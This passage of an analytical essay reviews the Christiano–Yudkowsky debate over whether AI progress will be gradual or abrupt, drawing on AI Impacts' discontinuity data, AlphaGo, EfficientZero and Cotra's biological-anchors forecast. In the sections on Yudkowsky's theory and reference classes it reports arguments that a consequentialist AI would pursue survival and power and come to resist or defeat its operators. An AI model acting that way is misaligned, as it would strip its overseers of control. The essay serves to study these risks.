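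Christiano does not dispute any of this, but he thinks the Flyer needed a great deal of improvement before it mattered. By then many people were working on aeroplanes, and aviation was starting to look like an ordinary industry. He also thinks few people had worked on flight before the Wrights because the first aeroplane was not going to be worth much. In a group discussion with Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Rob Bensinger of MIRI compared Christiano's picture, as he understood it, to buried treasure. Nearly everyone knows where the treasure is and that it won't make them rich.

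The atomic bomb fits Christiano's view less easily, and he called it the outer limit of what looks plausible for AI. Yudkowsky remarked that someone could make even nuclear weapons look like business as usual by choosing the right graph, such as one that divides the destruction by the whole industry's spending. Christiano replied that the bomb was extreme, but not nearly as extreme as what Yudkowsky expects from AI. The Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. He thought a few more years and another few tens of billions would have made the bomb significantly better than conventional weapons per dollar, but not insanely better.

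Christiano and Yudkowsky both have a point, because the size of the jump depends on the measure. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) estimates that nuclear weapons delivered about 7,000 years of progress at once in energy released per unit of weight. In energy per dollar, they may not have been an improvement, although the evidence is weak. Better cost figures would help Christiano's case, since his argument is about what investors can buy and when. They would do less to answer Yudkowsky, who worries about what the first working system can do, whatever it costs.

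Shah and Bensinger disagreed about how to use the atomic bomb as a precedent. Shah supposed, for illustration, that one technology in 20 had caused a sudden large jump. He would then start with a 5% chance for AI and raise it if he learned something special about the technology, such as that it relied on entirely new physics. He saw nothing like that in AI. Bensinger thought the relevant precedent was humans, who have already taken over the world once. He compared Shah's method to walking into a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books.

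### AI Impacts' count of jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, investigated how common such jumps are. It published the results in 2015 and last updated them substantially in April 2020. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, using their own knowledge, internet searches and suggestions from the public. They then chose measures they could find data for, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day. They studied 38 trends in about 21 areas.

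AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800 today, that is 100 years of progress in five years, which AI Impacts counts as a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts ignored discontinuities under ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a discontinuity robust if the researchers judged that the jump clearly broke from the earlier trend.

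| | All of ten years or more | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) identifies ten events that each clearly added more to some measure than another century of the previous trend would have. These events caused 14 large and robust discontinuities, which accounted for an average of 14% of the total progress in a trend. Nearly a third of the trends contained a jump of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind, but most progress came in other ways, as Christiano would expect.

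The figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have them. It describes the result as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. But it studied some trends only over short periods, so it may have missed jumps in those.

The count of discontinuities also depends on what the researchers assumed the earlier trend was. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows 11 discontinuities if normal progress is linear or exponential, but none if it is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. A gradualist who expects accelerating growth could therefore see nothing unusual in the same data.

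Data from AI Impacts give some support to Christiano's claim that people make steadier progress on what they are trying to improve. AI Impacts separated product features, such as ship size, from measures closer to the purpose of the work, such as cotton cleaned per person. It found large discontinuities in 11 of the 16 trends in product features and in none of the six trends in product performance. But six is a small number, and the count evidently leaves out two apparent thousand-year jumps in early cotton cleaning, which AI Impacts thought might only reflect poor records.

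The study has little on the Wright Flyer. Its airspeed series runs from 1903 to 1976 and has one discontinuity, a 19-year jump by the Fairey Delta 2 in 1956. Because the series begins in 1903, it can't show the change from no powered flight to some. But a table in the comments on the *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* lists the Wright brothers as a big plausible discontinuity.

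The results for AI look gradual. Between 1984 and 2018, the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by ten or more years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. Image recognition didn't either in 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network that drew many researchers to deep learning, won a major competition. But there were only two years of earlier results to compare AlexNet with.

No count of this kind would change Yudkowsky's mind much. He told Christiano that he is "straight-up expecting AGI to be different", and that if AGI were like coal or nuclear weapons, he would be no more worried about it than about them. Christiano accepted that this position was coherent, but wished it came with some prediction about how AI would look different before the end.

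### AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and transformers

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Yudkowsky sees this as a good example of a small innovation breaking a trend, since most of AlphaGo's ingredients already existed and no earlier program had come close.

Christiano tried to estimate how far ahead of the trend AlphaGo was. Go players measure strength in stones, the extra moves a weaker player receives at the start. Programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. The first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the best program of four years earlier, and one of those stones came from more powerful hardware, so it was roughly on trend. He thought the version that beat the best humans was only slightly ahead.

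DeepMind's later programs were much further ahead of the earlier trend. Christiano converted their strength to Elo, a rating system that predicts how often one player will beat another. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaZero was about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012, and earlier progress had been about 200 points a year. That is 16 years of progress in about five, so AlphaZero was 11 years early. Some of the gain came from hardware, and a program's games against itself tend to exaggerate its rating. Christiano began the conversation with an estimate of about five years and ended with a best guess of ten, which he agreed was a lot bigger. By AI Impacts' standard, AlphaZero would be at the lower edge of a moderate discontinuity.

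Yudkowsky was suspicious of measuring Go progress in stones, because people can always find a measure that makes a past event seem predictable. Christiano replied that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky did not remember anyone in AI announcing a year in advance that they would beat the professionals. He asked whether Christiano had predicted it at the time, which would have impressed him far more than a trend line drawn afterwards.

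Christiano attributes the jump in Go to the field's move from lone programmers to a large laboratory. He suggested plotting a program's strength against research spending as well as against time. If a single smooth curve covered both the lone programmers and DeepMind, that would support his explanation. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to argue next that nobody could produce a similar jump in general AI by spending more, because its developers will already be spending all they can afford. A smooth curve for Go would not show whether that is true.

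AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, surprised specialists even after the first AlphaFold had surprised them. Yudkowsky said that it combined many existing pieces in a way only DeepMind knew how to, and that no rival had anything 90% as good. Christiano replied that he had no idea what it was good for or how many people worked on the problem, but guessed that its economic value was small. His rule of gradual progress is about valuable technologies, so a jump in one with little economic value doesn't count for much against it.

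Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaFold 2 had not had much effect on the world, but he blamed bureaucracy. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and bureaucracy caused the rest of the wait. To choose between these readings, we would need to know how much people were spending on protein prediction before AlphaFold 2, and how much its predictions were worth to the laboratories that used them. Christiano's rule would fit if both amounts were small, but large amounts would be a problem for it, even if regulators delayed the profits.

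Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about what counts as a jump in the case of transformers, the neural network design behind GPT-3. Yudkowsky offered transformers as an example of a key insight. Christiano thought they would hardly show up on a graph of translation quality over time. He estimated that an older design, the LSTM, would be about three times less efficient than a transformer at language modelling if researchers kept improving it. He also cited a measurement that the computing power needed for a standard image task halves in a bit over a year. At that rate, a threefold saving equals about two years of progress.

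Yudkowsky replied that an idea can be necessary even if its effect doesn't show on a graph. His example was an early technique for training deep networks, which he thought had led people to look for better ones. He said nobody could match modern results using only the methods that came before it. Christiano did not think the technique had been very important.

One could test whether the threefold gap between the two designs holds at larger sizes. If it stays at about three, transformers only save money, and a richer laboratory could have managed without them. If it grows with size, transformers make possible something that the older design could not do at any realistic price. Yudkowsky asked whether the two designs converged at large scales, and Christiano pointed him to a published graph. But Yudkowsky would not say which future innovations he would count as fundamental, because he did not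 want to help anyone find them, so his rule is hard for anyone else to apply.

### EfficientZero

On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky thought he was seeing a jump in AI progress. A new program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. DeepMind's MuZero, which learns how a game works and then plans by searching ahead, had trained on 200 million frames. Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" of modern AI. He thought it especially important because he saw this line of research as the main route to general AI, and because DeepMind had put substantial effort into it.

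The 2,000-fold difference in frames was misleading, since MuZero also reached higher scores. The EfficientZero paper compared scores after the same 100,000 frames and reported averages 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky thought that comparison was also nearly meaningless. He wanted to know the gain in sample efficiency, or how many more frames the old method would need to match the new one's play.

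Nobody had measured this. The paper's first author told Yudkowsky that the experiment would take too much time and computing power. The writer Gwern Branwen extended a graph in the paper and estimated that a version of MuZero that reuses old frames would need about four times as many frames.

Christiano found EfficientZero's fourfold gain in efficiency over MuZero believable and not very surprising. He guessed that MuZero had been about twice as efficient as the best method of a year before, which had perhaps been four times as efficient as its predecessor. Gains of 4x, 2x and 4x in successive years did not shock him in a field with so few people in it.

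Christiano then read the EfficientZero paper more closely and found that MuZero had never held the record for learning from so few frames. The previous record belonged to SPR, from a much smaller academic group. SPR was better at predicting what would happen in a game, MuZero was better at searching ahead, and EfficientZero did both. Christiano thought that simply combining the two older methods would have beaten the record, and that academics had not done so because MuZero's search was hard to rebuild.

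Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's worldview had to "either defy or excuse" a jump like this. Christiano could doubt that the result was real, or explain why it did not count. If the excuse was that nobody had worked hard on the problem for two years, Yudkowsky could reply that, in his own view, the last step to dangerous AI could come from a similarly neglected area.

Christiano did not accept that choice. He thought a fourfold gain becomes gradually less likely as earlier progress gets slower and as more people aim at the same target. If DeepMind had made a similar effort in 2020 and failed, he would have given a new project a 10 to 20% chance of big progress, so its success would have surprised him without refuting his view. He added that Yudkowsky could not gain much by pointing to isolated 10% events. Yudkowsky would have to show that he had given such events a higher probability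 in advance, and lose credit each time nothing unusual happened.

Ngo pressed Christiano on whether DeepMind had really neglected sample efficiency on Atari games. Ngo argued that if the company considered Atari games and sample efficiency important steps towards general AI but failed to work on them, that would count against the view that people aim directly at general AI and make smooth progress. Christiano replied that learning one game in two hours was among the less interesting things one could do with Atari, and that DeepMind might well agree.

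The evidence that followed mostly supported Christiano. Beth Barnes, another participant, heard from a friend at DeepMind that researchers there had already tried the central idea. They were not concerned with sample efficiency at the time, and ignored the idea for a while when it did not help. DeepMind also published a similar method, in a paper that barely mentioned sample efficiency on Atari. One experiment in the paper added SPR's style of prediction to MuZero and roughly doubled MuZero's efficiency, about what Christiano would have guessed.

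On 5 November, Karnofsky asked why Yudkowsky had not withdrawn his claim when he heard the fourfold estimate. Yudkowsky said this was probably his fault. He had first thought the gain was tenfold to a hundredfold. A fourfold gain over two years was the normal rate of software improvement and did not challenge Christiano's view.

Three weeks later, Christiano argued that he deserved credit because the gain had turned out much smaller than Yudkowsky first believed, DeepMind had not fallen behind, and it did not seem to care much about the measure. Yudkowsky replied, "you win a Bayes point". He thought he had rushed to share exciting news without allowing for how often such news proves less impressive on inspection. But he also argued that a single case should not decide much. If progress is jerky, Christiano should earn a little credit most weeks, and Yudkowsky should win back more once every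 year or two.

Suppose, for illustration, that Christiano gives a 1% chance to a real jump in any month and Yudkowsky gives 5%. Each month without a jump is then about 0.06 bits of evidence for Christiano's view, and each jump is about 2.3 bits for Yudkowsky's, so one jump would cancel out about 39 quiet months. They would need to agree in advance on what counts as a jump, because otherwise Yudkowsky could count any exciting paper as one and Christiano could explain any jump away as gradual progress.

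### What counts as a crowded field

Christiano can explain jumps in Go and Atari by saying that few people worked on them, but this depends on where he draws the boundary of a field. A commenter on the exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky pointed out that few people were trying to build heavier-than-air machines when the Wright brothers began, although flight in general, including balloons and airships, was somewhat crowded. If a small group found a new route to powerful AI, someone could say afterwards that few people had worked on that route, even though AI as a whole was crowded.

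A reply in the same thread defended the gradualist rule, arguing that new technologies usually start out worse than the ones they replace, as early cars did, and that in important areas people invest heavily in them before they overtake. Observers would therefore see the new technology gradually catching up and have time to react. The commenter agreed that this often happens, but doubted that an AI has to be a finished product to be dangerous, since a laboratory system could do harm before investors would usually notice it.

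Christiano's best answer was to rank fields by how crowded they are before anyone knows the result. He ranked EfficientZero as the least crowded, followed by language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, and then language modelling and computer vision in 2021. He expects anything close to world-changing AI to be far more crowded than any of these, with at least a thousand times as much work behind it as EfficientZero had.

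Based on the ranking, he also said that a big commercial use of AI would count against his view if it came from a clever insight in an uncrowded area. For example, he would be "actually for real surprised" if the Atari paper turned out to be a crucial ingredient in getting robots to work, because much larger teams with over $100 million in funding were already working on robotics.

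## Arguing from a theory of intelligence or from past trends

Christiano and Yudkowsky could not agree on which past technologies resemble AI, and Yudkowsky did not think past technologies should settle the matter. He relies on a theory of what intelligence is, which he thinks holds for systems not yet built. In an exchange on 14 September 2021, recorded in the transcripts of Christiano and colleagues, Ngo asked him what the theory had successfully predicted. Soares, who was moderating, suspected that Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about what conclusions a given observation permits, and that this might be why Yudkowsky's probabilities were concentrated and Ngo's were not.

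### What Yudkowsky's theory contains

One part of Yudkowsky's theory is recursive self-improvement, the accelerating process that he compares to a chain reaction. Another is consequentialism, which in this debate means choosing actions by predicting their results. (Philosophers use the same word for a view about what makes actions right.) A consequentialist AI also looks for obstacles and searches for ways around them. Shah summarized Yudkowsky's argument that such reasoning leads to disaster and sent the summary to Ngo and Yudkowsky for correction. It appears in the transcripts of Christiano and colleagues. In this account, plans that change the world need consequentialist reasoning, so developers who keep selecting for impressive results will eventually produce it. But selecting for results does not determine which goals the plans serve, and an AI can reach most goals more easily if it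 survives and gains power.

The third part is expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 90% chance of earning £100 is worth £90, and a 50% chance of earning £200 is worth £100, so someone who cares only about average earnings takes the second. People who choose inconsistently can lose money for nothing. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. Starting with juice, she can pay for coffee, then tea, then juice again, and end up three pennies poorer. Yudkowsky concludes that a mind that solves many hard problems will tend to weigh outcomes and probabilities in roughly this way, because otherwise it would waste resources.

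He expects the theory to apply to new systems because very different tasks draw on the same skills. In an earlier conversation with Ngo, also among the transcripts of Christiano and colleagues, he compared this to training a system to drive red cars, which will also be able to drive blue cars whether or not anyone wanted that. He thinks the skills needed to prove theorems and to manipulate people overlap in a similar way, though less obviously, and that anyone who does not understand the overlap will overestimate how easily developers can develop one ability without the other.

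Ngo thought an AI might become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals about the outside world. He counted GPT-3 as some evidence for this, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without pursuing goals much. He also granted that GPT-3 was evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 was still shallow, and he doubted that adding layers alone would change that. Ngo and Yudkowsky could therefore both fit GPT-3 into their views, and neither had predicted what such a system could do.

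### Ngo's request for predictions

Ngo worried that people easily overrate a theory that fits the data they already have. Scientists guard against this by making predictions that could fail, and he was surprised that Yudkowsky seemed unconcerned about the lack of such predictions here. He expected a deep theory to be useful in places where nobody had thought of applying it.

Yudkowsky first answered with familiar facts. People want some things more than others and expect some events more than others. If a regulation stops someone from making money one way, they look for another. He thought the Apollo programme was better evidence for utility than anything in economics, because humans had gone to the moon even though evolution had shaped them to run around the savanna. Ngo objected that any theory can accommodate facts like these. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that a false theory would not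 validly imply all of them. He compared Ngo to someone who is told that evolutionary psychology predicts people enjoy sex and dismisses this as common sense, without noticing that organisms could have evolved to enjoy rolling down hills.

He also thought they had to use old data. There are only two large examples of general optimisation processes, natural selection and humans, and everyone has already seen what both did. He argued that people who refuse to reason from those two cases will still make predictions about AI, but will base them on unstated theories.

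This answers part of Ngo's objection. A familiar fact can be strong evidence for a theory if the opposite would have contradicted the theory. But Ngo was also asking whether Yudkowsky had derived his predictions about AI correctly, and the familiar facts don't show that he had. Nearly everyone agrees that people want things and make plans, but far fewer agree that a network trained to answer questions will come to resist its operators.

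In the comments under the transcript, Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo was confusing two kinds of idea. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and astronomers confirmed it when they used it to find Neptune. Probability theory is a tool for reasoning, so nobody should expect it to produce a discovery like that. Yudkowsky thought the proper question was how we know that a real system ends up close to the abstraction. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense outside a few artificial cases. He would struggle to refute the theory that the economy is a fluid, for example, since money does flow and markets can be turbulent. He wanted predictions mainly because they help to distinguish a precise concept from an evocative metaphor.

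John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, made the kind of prediction Ngo wanted. A bacterium can often turn chemical A into chemical B by one route and back again by another, and it wastes energy if it runs both at once. Wentworth predicted that biologists could assign a value to each chemical in the cell, including its energy carriers, such that the cell suppresses any reaction that uses up more value than it creates. Suppose A is worth 5, B is worth 3 and a unit of energy is worth 1. The cell should suppress a reaction that uses one A and one unit of energy to make one B, since it uses up 6 and creates 3. It should allow a reaction that uses one B and one unit of energy to make one A, since it uses up 4 and creates 5. If no set of values worked, Wentworth would expect biologists to find some benefit to the cell that they had overlooked. If they looked and found none, he said, that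 would count heavily against expected utility theory.

Ngo called Wentworth's example very useful. It works because Wentworth said in advance which resources to count and what would count as failure. However, Wentworth had not seen any experimental results, and a successful test would support a claim about metabolism shaped by billions of years of selection. Developers would still need to know how much waste remains in an artificial network after a few months of training.

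### Whether the theory resembles a law of physics

An engineer can use thermodynamics to reject a perpetual motion machine without studying the drawings. Yudkowsky used this example mostly to say that his own argument was weaker, telling Ngo that they would not be having the debate if it were a matter of thermodynamics. He said he is very confident only when he has a detailed formal theory that has made correct advance predictions. Otherwise he says "it sure looks like X" and stays alert for a miracle, meaning a surprise that his model did not allow for. When Ngo asked how likely such a miracle was to save humanity, Yudkowsky said less than 10%, mainly because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of one.

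Some commenters wanted to give deep theories more authority than that. One said that if he saw an engine more efficient than a Carnot engine, the theoretical ideal for heat engines, he would look for a hidden energy source before he doubted thermodynamics. Another, dxu, pointed out that conservation of energy follows from symmetries in the laws of physics, so nobody can drop it without changing the rest of physics. In dxu's view, critics of Yudkowsky should say which feature of AI makes his theory inapplicable, and asking for predictions in general is a shortcut. Ngo thought this put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because by the same rule he would have to accept that AI is the next stage of capitalism until he could refute the details.

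The comparison with thermodynamics breaks down because Yudkowsky's model of intelligence, as he told Ngo, rules out "very very little". Soares suggested that Yudkowsky was at least confident that humanity would not pass slowly through a stage of AI between shallow memorisers and frightening planners. Yudkowsky answered that his model allowed this, and that he would have no right to complain if it happened. Gradual change would surprise him without refuting his theory, whereas a working perpetual motion machine would force an engineer to give up a law of thermodynamics.

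Yudkowsky was firmest in ruling out one outcome. He did not think anyone could get an AI to make two strawberries identical down to the cell, and put them on a plate, without the world ending. He chose this task because it seemed to require inventing a whole field of engineering without being able to run many detailed simulations that take little computation. He granted that a safe way of doing it might exist, but expected researchers to find the dangerous way first. That is a forecast about the order of discoveries, which expected utility theory does not cover.

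Someone can accept most of the theory and still expect gradual change. In his response, Shah expressed "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger and that developers will eventually build systems that use it. But he expects AI to move gradually from shallow rules of thumb to deeper ones, and eventually to consequentialist reasoning, while he thinks Yudkowsky expects a sharper change.

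### When the theory described the wrong step

Yudkowsky's theory has already had one test. In 2008 he argued to Hanson that AI could advance quickly because it would improve itself. AI did advance quickly, but because researchers used far more computing power to train neural networks. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had missed this duller way for Hanson to be wrong, and called it a case of the Law of Earlier Failure. His example of the law was a company that worries about serving a million users but fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build its app.

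Yudkowsky did not think his claims about self-improvement were false, because he had always meant that it would take AI much further once AI was capable enough, not that it would bring AI up to human level. Ngo replied that the argument had also relied on an unstated premise, that nothing else would come along and make self-improvement less relevant. He said that including this premise turns a correct argument about the wrong subject into an incorrect argument. Yudkowsky said "Sure", and added that people should learn to state such premises aloud.

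Ngo then applied the point to the present. Yudkowsky's case for extinction needs a similar premise about consequentialism. If another surprising revolution is likely before general AI arrives, people should be less sure of that premise, even if they have no idea what the revolution will be. Yudkowsky answered that he already allowed for unknown surprises and saw no reason to expect one there. This is partly fair, since a surprise could also make matters worse. But the mistake of 2008 concerned the path to powerful AI, which is what the two camps disagree about. In another discussion, Yudkowsky granted that growth without self-improvement made it more plausible that AI could stay at interesting levels below superintelligence for a while, though he wasn't sure that this would help.

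### Cotra's forecast from biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy is the best-known attempt to forecast general AI from trends. She asked how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world, and when someone could afford it. She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOPs.

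She estimated the computation required from biology. One anchor was the computation that a human brain performs, adjusted for how far ahead the AI has to plan, from seconds to years. Another was all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution, most of it in tiny worms called nematodes. She weighted and combined the anchors. She then extended three trends: how much companies would spend, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how much less computation better algorithms would need for a given result. Together, these give the growth in effective compute, computation adjusted for how efficiently researchers use it.

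According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's attack and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered in December 2021 with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, an imaginary dialogue that begins in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that people can sometimes foresee that a technology will arrive, because the problem must have a solution and many people are working on it, but can almost never foresee when, at least until it is about two years away. He thought the amount of computation a brain uses was a very poor guide to how much an artificial system would need, because nobody knew how the system would work, and he expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. In 1900, an estimate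 of the engine power needed for flight would have been of little use to someone who did not know how to build an aeroplane.

Separately, he argued that Cotra's dates were too late, because if the current approach would take until the 2050s, people would look hard for a better one and would probably find it.

Karnofsky replied that biological anchors was the largest input to his expectations, apart from his trust in other people's views. He agreed with parts of the essay but thought most of it attacked assumptions about how people would build transformative AI that Cotra had said she was not making. He read her as estimating when a costly method would become affordable. He called that date a soft upper bound because a cleverer method could only bring it forward.

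Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence by having an imaginary Open Philanthropy speaker admit that, because we don't know how to build AI, it could also need far more computation than the biological figure, in which case the date would not be an upper bound either. Yudkowsky noted that Cotra's proposal already used about ten trillion times the computation of a single brain, the figure earlier forecasters had relied on. Both men reasoned correctly from different assumptions. Karnofsky's bound holds if today's methods would work with enough computation, and Yudkowsky doubted that they would.

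### How the forecast has fared

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander credits Cotra with predicting much of what followed her forecast, including the importance of computing power, but thinks her median date no longer looks plausible. He writes that most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra had moved her own to 2040 by 2022. Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added AI's contribution to AI research, moved the median only from 2053 to 2043.

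Alexander relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with data from Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Their forecasts for spending and the price of computation were close. Their largest error was on algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to grow about 30% a year but which roughly tripled each year.

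Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and the requirement at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. The table shows how long steady growth from 2020 would take to close it.

| Assumption about growth | Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6-fold | 21.6 | About 2042 |
| Actual growth in raw computation, forecast algorithms | 4.7-fold | 17.9 | About 2038 |
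| Forecast growth in raw computation, actual algorithms | 8.3-fold | 13.1 | About 2033 |
| Both as they turned out | 10.7-fold | 11.7 | About 2032 |

The real models are more complicated, but Crox got a similar result, 2030, when he put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model. A mistake in the biology would have mattered much less. A requirement ten times larger would delay the date by about two years at the growth rate Cotra expected and by one year at the actual rate.

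Cotra had taken her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly from one paper, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computation a network needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system. That amount had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 70% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress, partly because the researchers had been aiming directly at a simple benchmark, and she said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Later research suggested adjusting in the opposite direction, because progress looks slow on an easy task, where people have already found the best improvements, and can look ten times faster on a hard one.

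The blogger Nostalgebraist warned that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two uncertain numbers, and mentioned the algorithm figure almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for some of its most important numbers.

The report now looks poor as a probability forecast because it gave less than a 10% chance to transformative AI arriving by today's median forecast date. If it arrives by 2031, a rival who gave that a 50% chance will outscore Cotra by about 2.3 bits under a logarithmic scoring rule. Yudkowsky could not easily claim that advantage, because he published no distribution of dates, only half-serious 50–50 odds on 2030 in a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Karnofsky's defence of the report as an upper bound has held up better, since an early arrival is consistent with it. But an upper bound that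 is twenty years too late is little help to anyone planning a safety programme.

Yudkowsky's criticisms have also proved only partly right. Alexander thinks he was basically right that AI would come earlier than Cotra expected, but not for the reason he stressed, since no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. The largest break Alexander finds since Cotra's report came around 2024, when developers began to let models do much more computation while answering. He doubts that this is the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant. Because of it, though, nobody has tested whether adding layers alone would have been enough.

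None of this is much evidence of how sharp the threshold will be, because Cotra forecast a date and both camps expected progress in the underlying technology to be fairly smooth. The record gives gradualists modest support, since effective compute proved to be a useful measure across a large range of systems. But the measure has not yet been tested in a period when AI does most of the research.

### Choosing the reference class

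Cotra was wrong about algorithms because she relied on the wrong past cases. The AlexNet figures were accurate, but she used progress on an old image task to predict progress at the frontier. Forecasters who extend trends always have to choose which past cases to use, and they can't determine the right choice from the trend alone.

Forecasters can accept the same facts about past trends and still start from base rates of 0%, 39% or 69% for a large jump in AI, depending on which trends they compare it to. Someone who counts AI as a typical technology can start from 39%, the share of AI Impacts' trends that had a large jump. A gradualist can argue that developers are trying to make AI useful, so it belongs with the trends in product performance, none of which had a large jump. A defender of the sharp-threshold view can answer that nobody is trying to improve an AI's ability to defeat its operators,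 which is a by-product of other work. On this view, it is more like the trends in product features, 69% of which had large jumps.

Ngo and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from Covid-19 about how governments would respond to AI. Yudkowsky recalled that American regulators had stopped hospitals from using their own virus tests, and he expected governments to respond to AI similarly, either doing nothing in advance or doing exactly the wrong thing. Ngo suggested another lesson, that governments will restrict new technologies at colossal expense to avoid even a small risk of great harm. Yudkowsky thought this was absurdly optimistic, and pointed out that governments had not agreed on an effective global ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Ngo said he was not predicting such a response, only showing that Yudkowsky had picked the pessimistic interpretation. He added that many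 countries had imposed lockdowns of unprecedented severity, which Yudkowsky admitted he had not foreseen.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by choosing the reference class before they know the answer and by showing how the forecast changes with other choices. Cotra did this for her biological anchors. Her highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. Her treatment of algorithms was more vulnerable to the problem because she relied on a narrow set of cases.

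### When a theory should override a trend

A trend is a poor guide once its causes change. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky illustrated this with Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a chip. He was happy to extend the trend to 2015 because human engineers produce that growth, but he did not trust extrapolations past the point where machines much faster than people design the chips. He later cited the economist Robert Lucas, who explained that the old relationship between inflation and unemployment broke down in the 1970s because employers and workers changed their expectations once the central bank changed its policy.

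The nuclear chain reaction is a case where theory gave a better prediction than past trends. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". That was a sensible reading of the experiments, which used far more energy than they released. Leo Szilard realised the same year that this would change if each neutron led to more than one new neutron on average, a reproduction factor above 1. In 1939 physicists found that uranium releases more than one neutron when it splits. Enrico Fermi's team then measured the reproduction factor in test piles that could not sustain a reaction, and improved their materials until the theory implied that a large enough pile would work. As they built the Chicago pile in 1942, they counted neutrons at each stage and calculated when it would become critical. Someone extrapolating from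 the useful power of earlier piles would have predicted almost none.

Theory has also misled physicists. Yudkowsky admires Albert Einstein for finding general relativity, his theory of gravity, largely by thinking about what a law of physics ought to look like. A commenter on *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* passed on a correction from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that Einstein had spent more than a year on a wrong approach and abandoned it partly because his calculations did not match the orbit of Mercury. His principles had narrowed the possibilities but had not led him to the right answer. The commenter added that physicists can easily get a lot of data, while people working on AI safety cannot.

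The case of Mercury's orbit helps Yudkowsky against Ngo in one respect. Astronomers had known about the unexplained drift in the orbit for decades before Einstein explained it, so old data can correct a theory as well as new data can. But they had measured the drift at about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), and Einstein could not adjust his theory to fit that number. The facts Yudkowsky offers, such as that people want some things more than others, are much easier for a theory to match.

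These two cases suggest that a theorist who asks others to ignore a trend should first explain which cause of the trend will change and name something people can measure before the change happens. The theory should also have survived a test it could have failed, and others should be able to derive its predictions without asking its author. The table applies these standards to both sides.

| | Fermi's pile | Yudkowsky's theory | Christiano's trends |
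|---|---|---|---|
| What changes, or why nothing does | Neutron gains exceed losses | AI finds a core of generality or takes over its own improvement | Investors and rivals keep making the easy improvements first |
| Measurable beforehand | Reproduction factor | Nothing that both sides accept | Spending, computing costs, speed of AI research |
| Test it could have failed | Neutron counts in test piles | Partly: general methods beat Hanson's specialised ones, but self-improvement did not come first | Partly: smooth growth held, but Cotra's rate was wrong |
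| Others can derive the predictions | Yes | Only in broad outline | Mostly |

Yudkowsky has struggled to convey his theory of intelligence to others. He told Ngo that understanding utility as he does would take exercises he did not know how to prescribe, such as finding ways to take money from inconsistent agents a few dozen times. Some readers sympathised, including Wentworth, who recognised the experience of seeing one simple structure in many places and said he could not quickly explain it either. They may be right about the structure, but readers who can't derive the conclusions themselves have to judge them by Yudkowsky's track record.

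Yudkowsky had a good reply to critics who demand detailed predictions only from his theory. He told Ngo that "Takeoff Speeds" also contains several theories, and asked whether Ngo had wondered what detailed predictions those had made. He said much of the essay explains why its theories need not fit the record of human evolution. Gradualists can extend a trend without much theory while people still do most of the research. But when they predict years of steady progress after AI takes over that work, they need a theory of why the trend will continue, because its causes will have changed.

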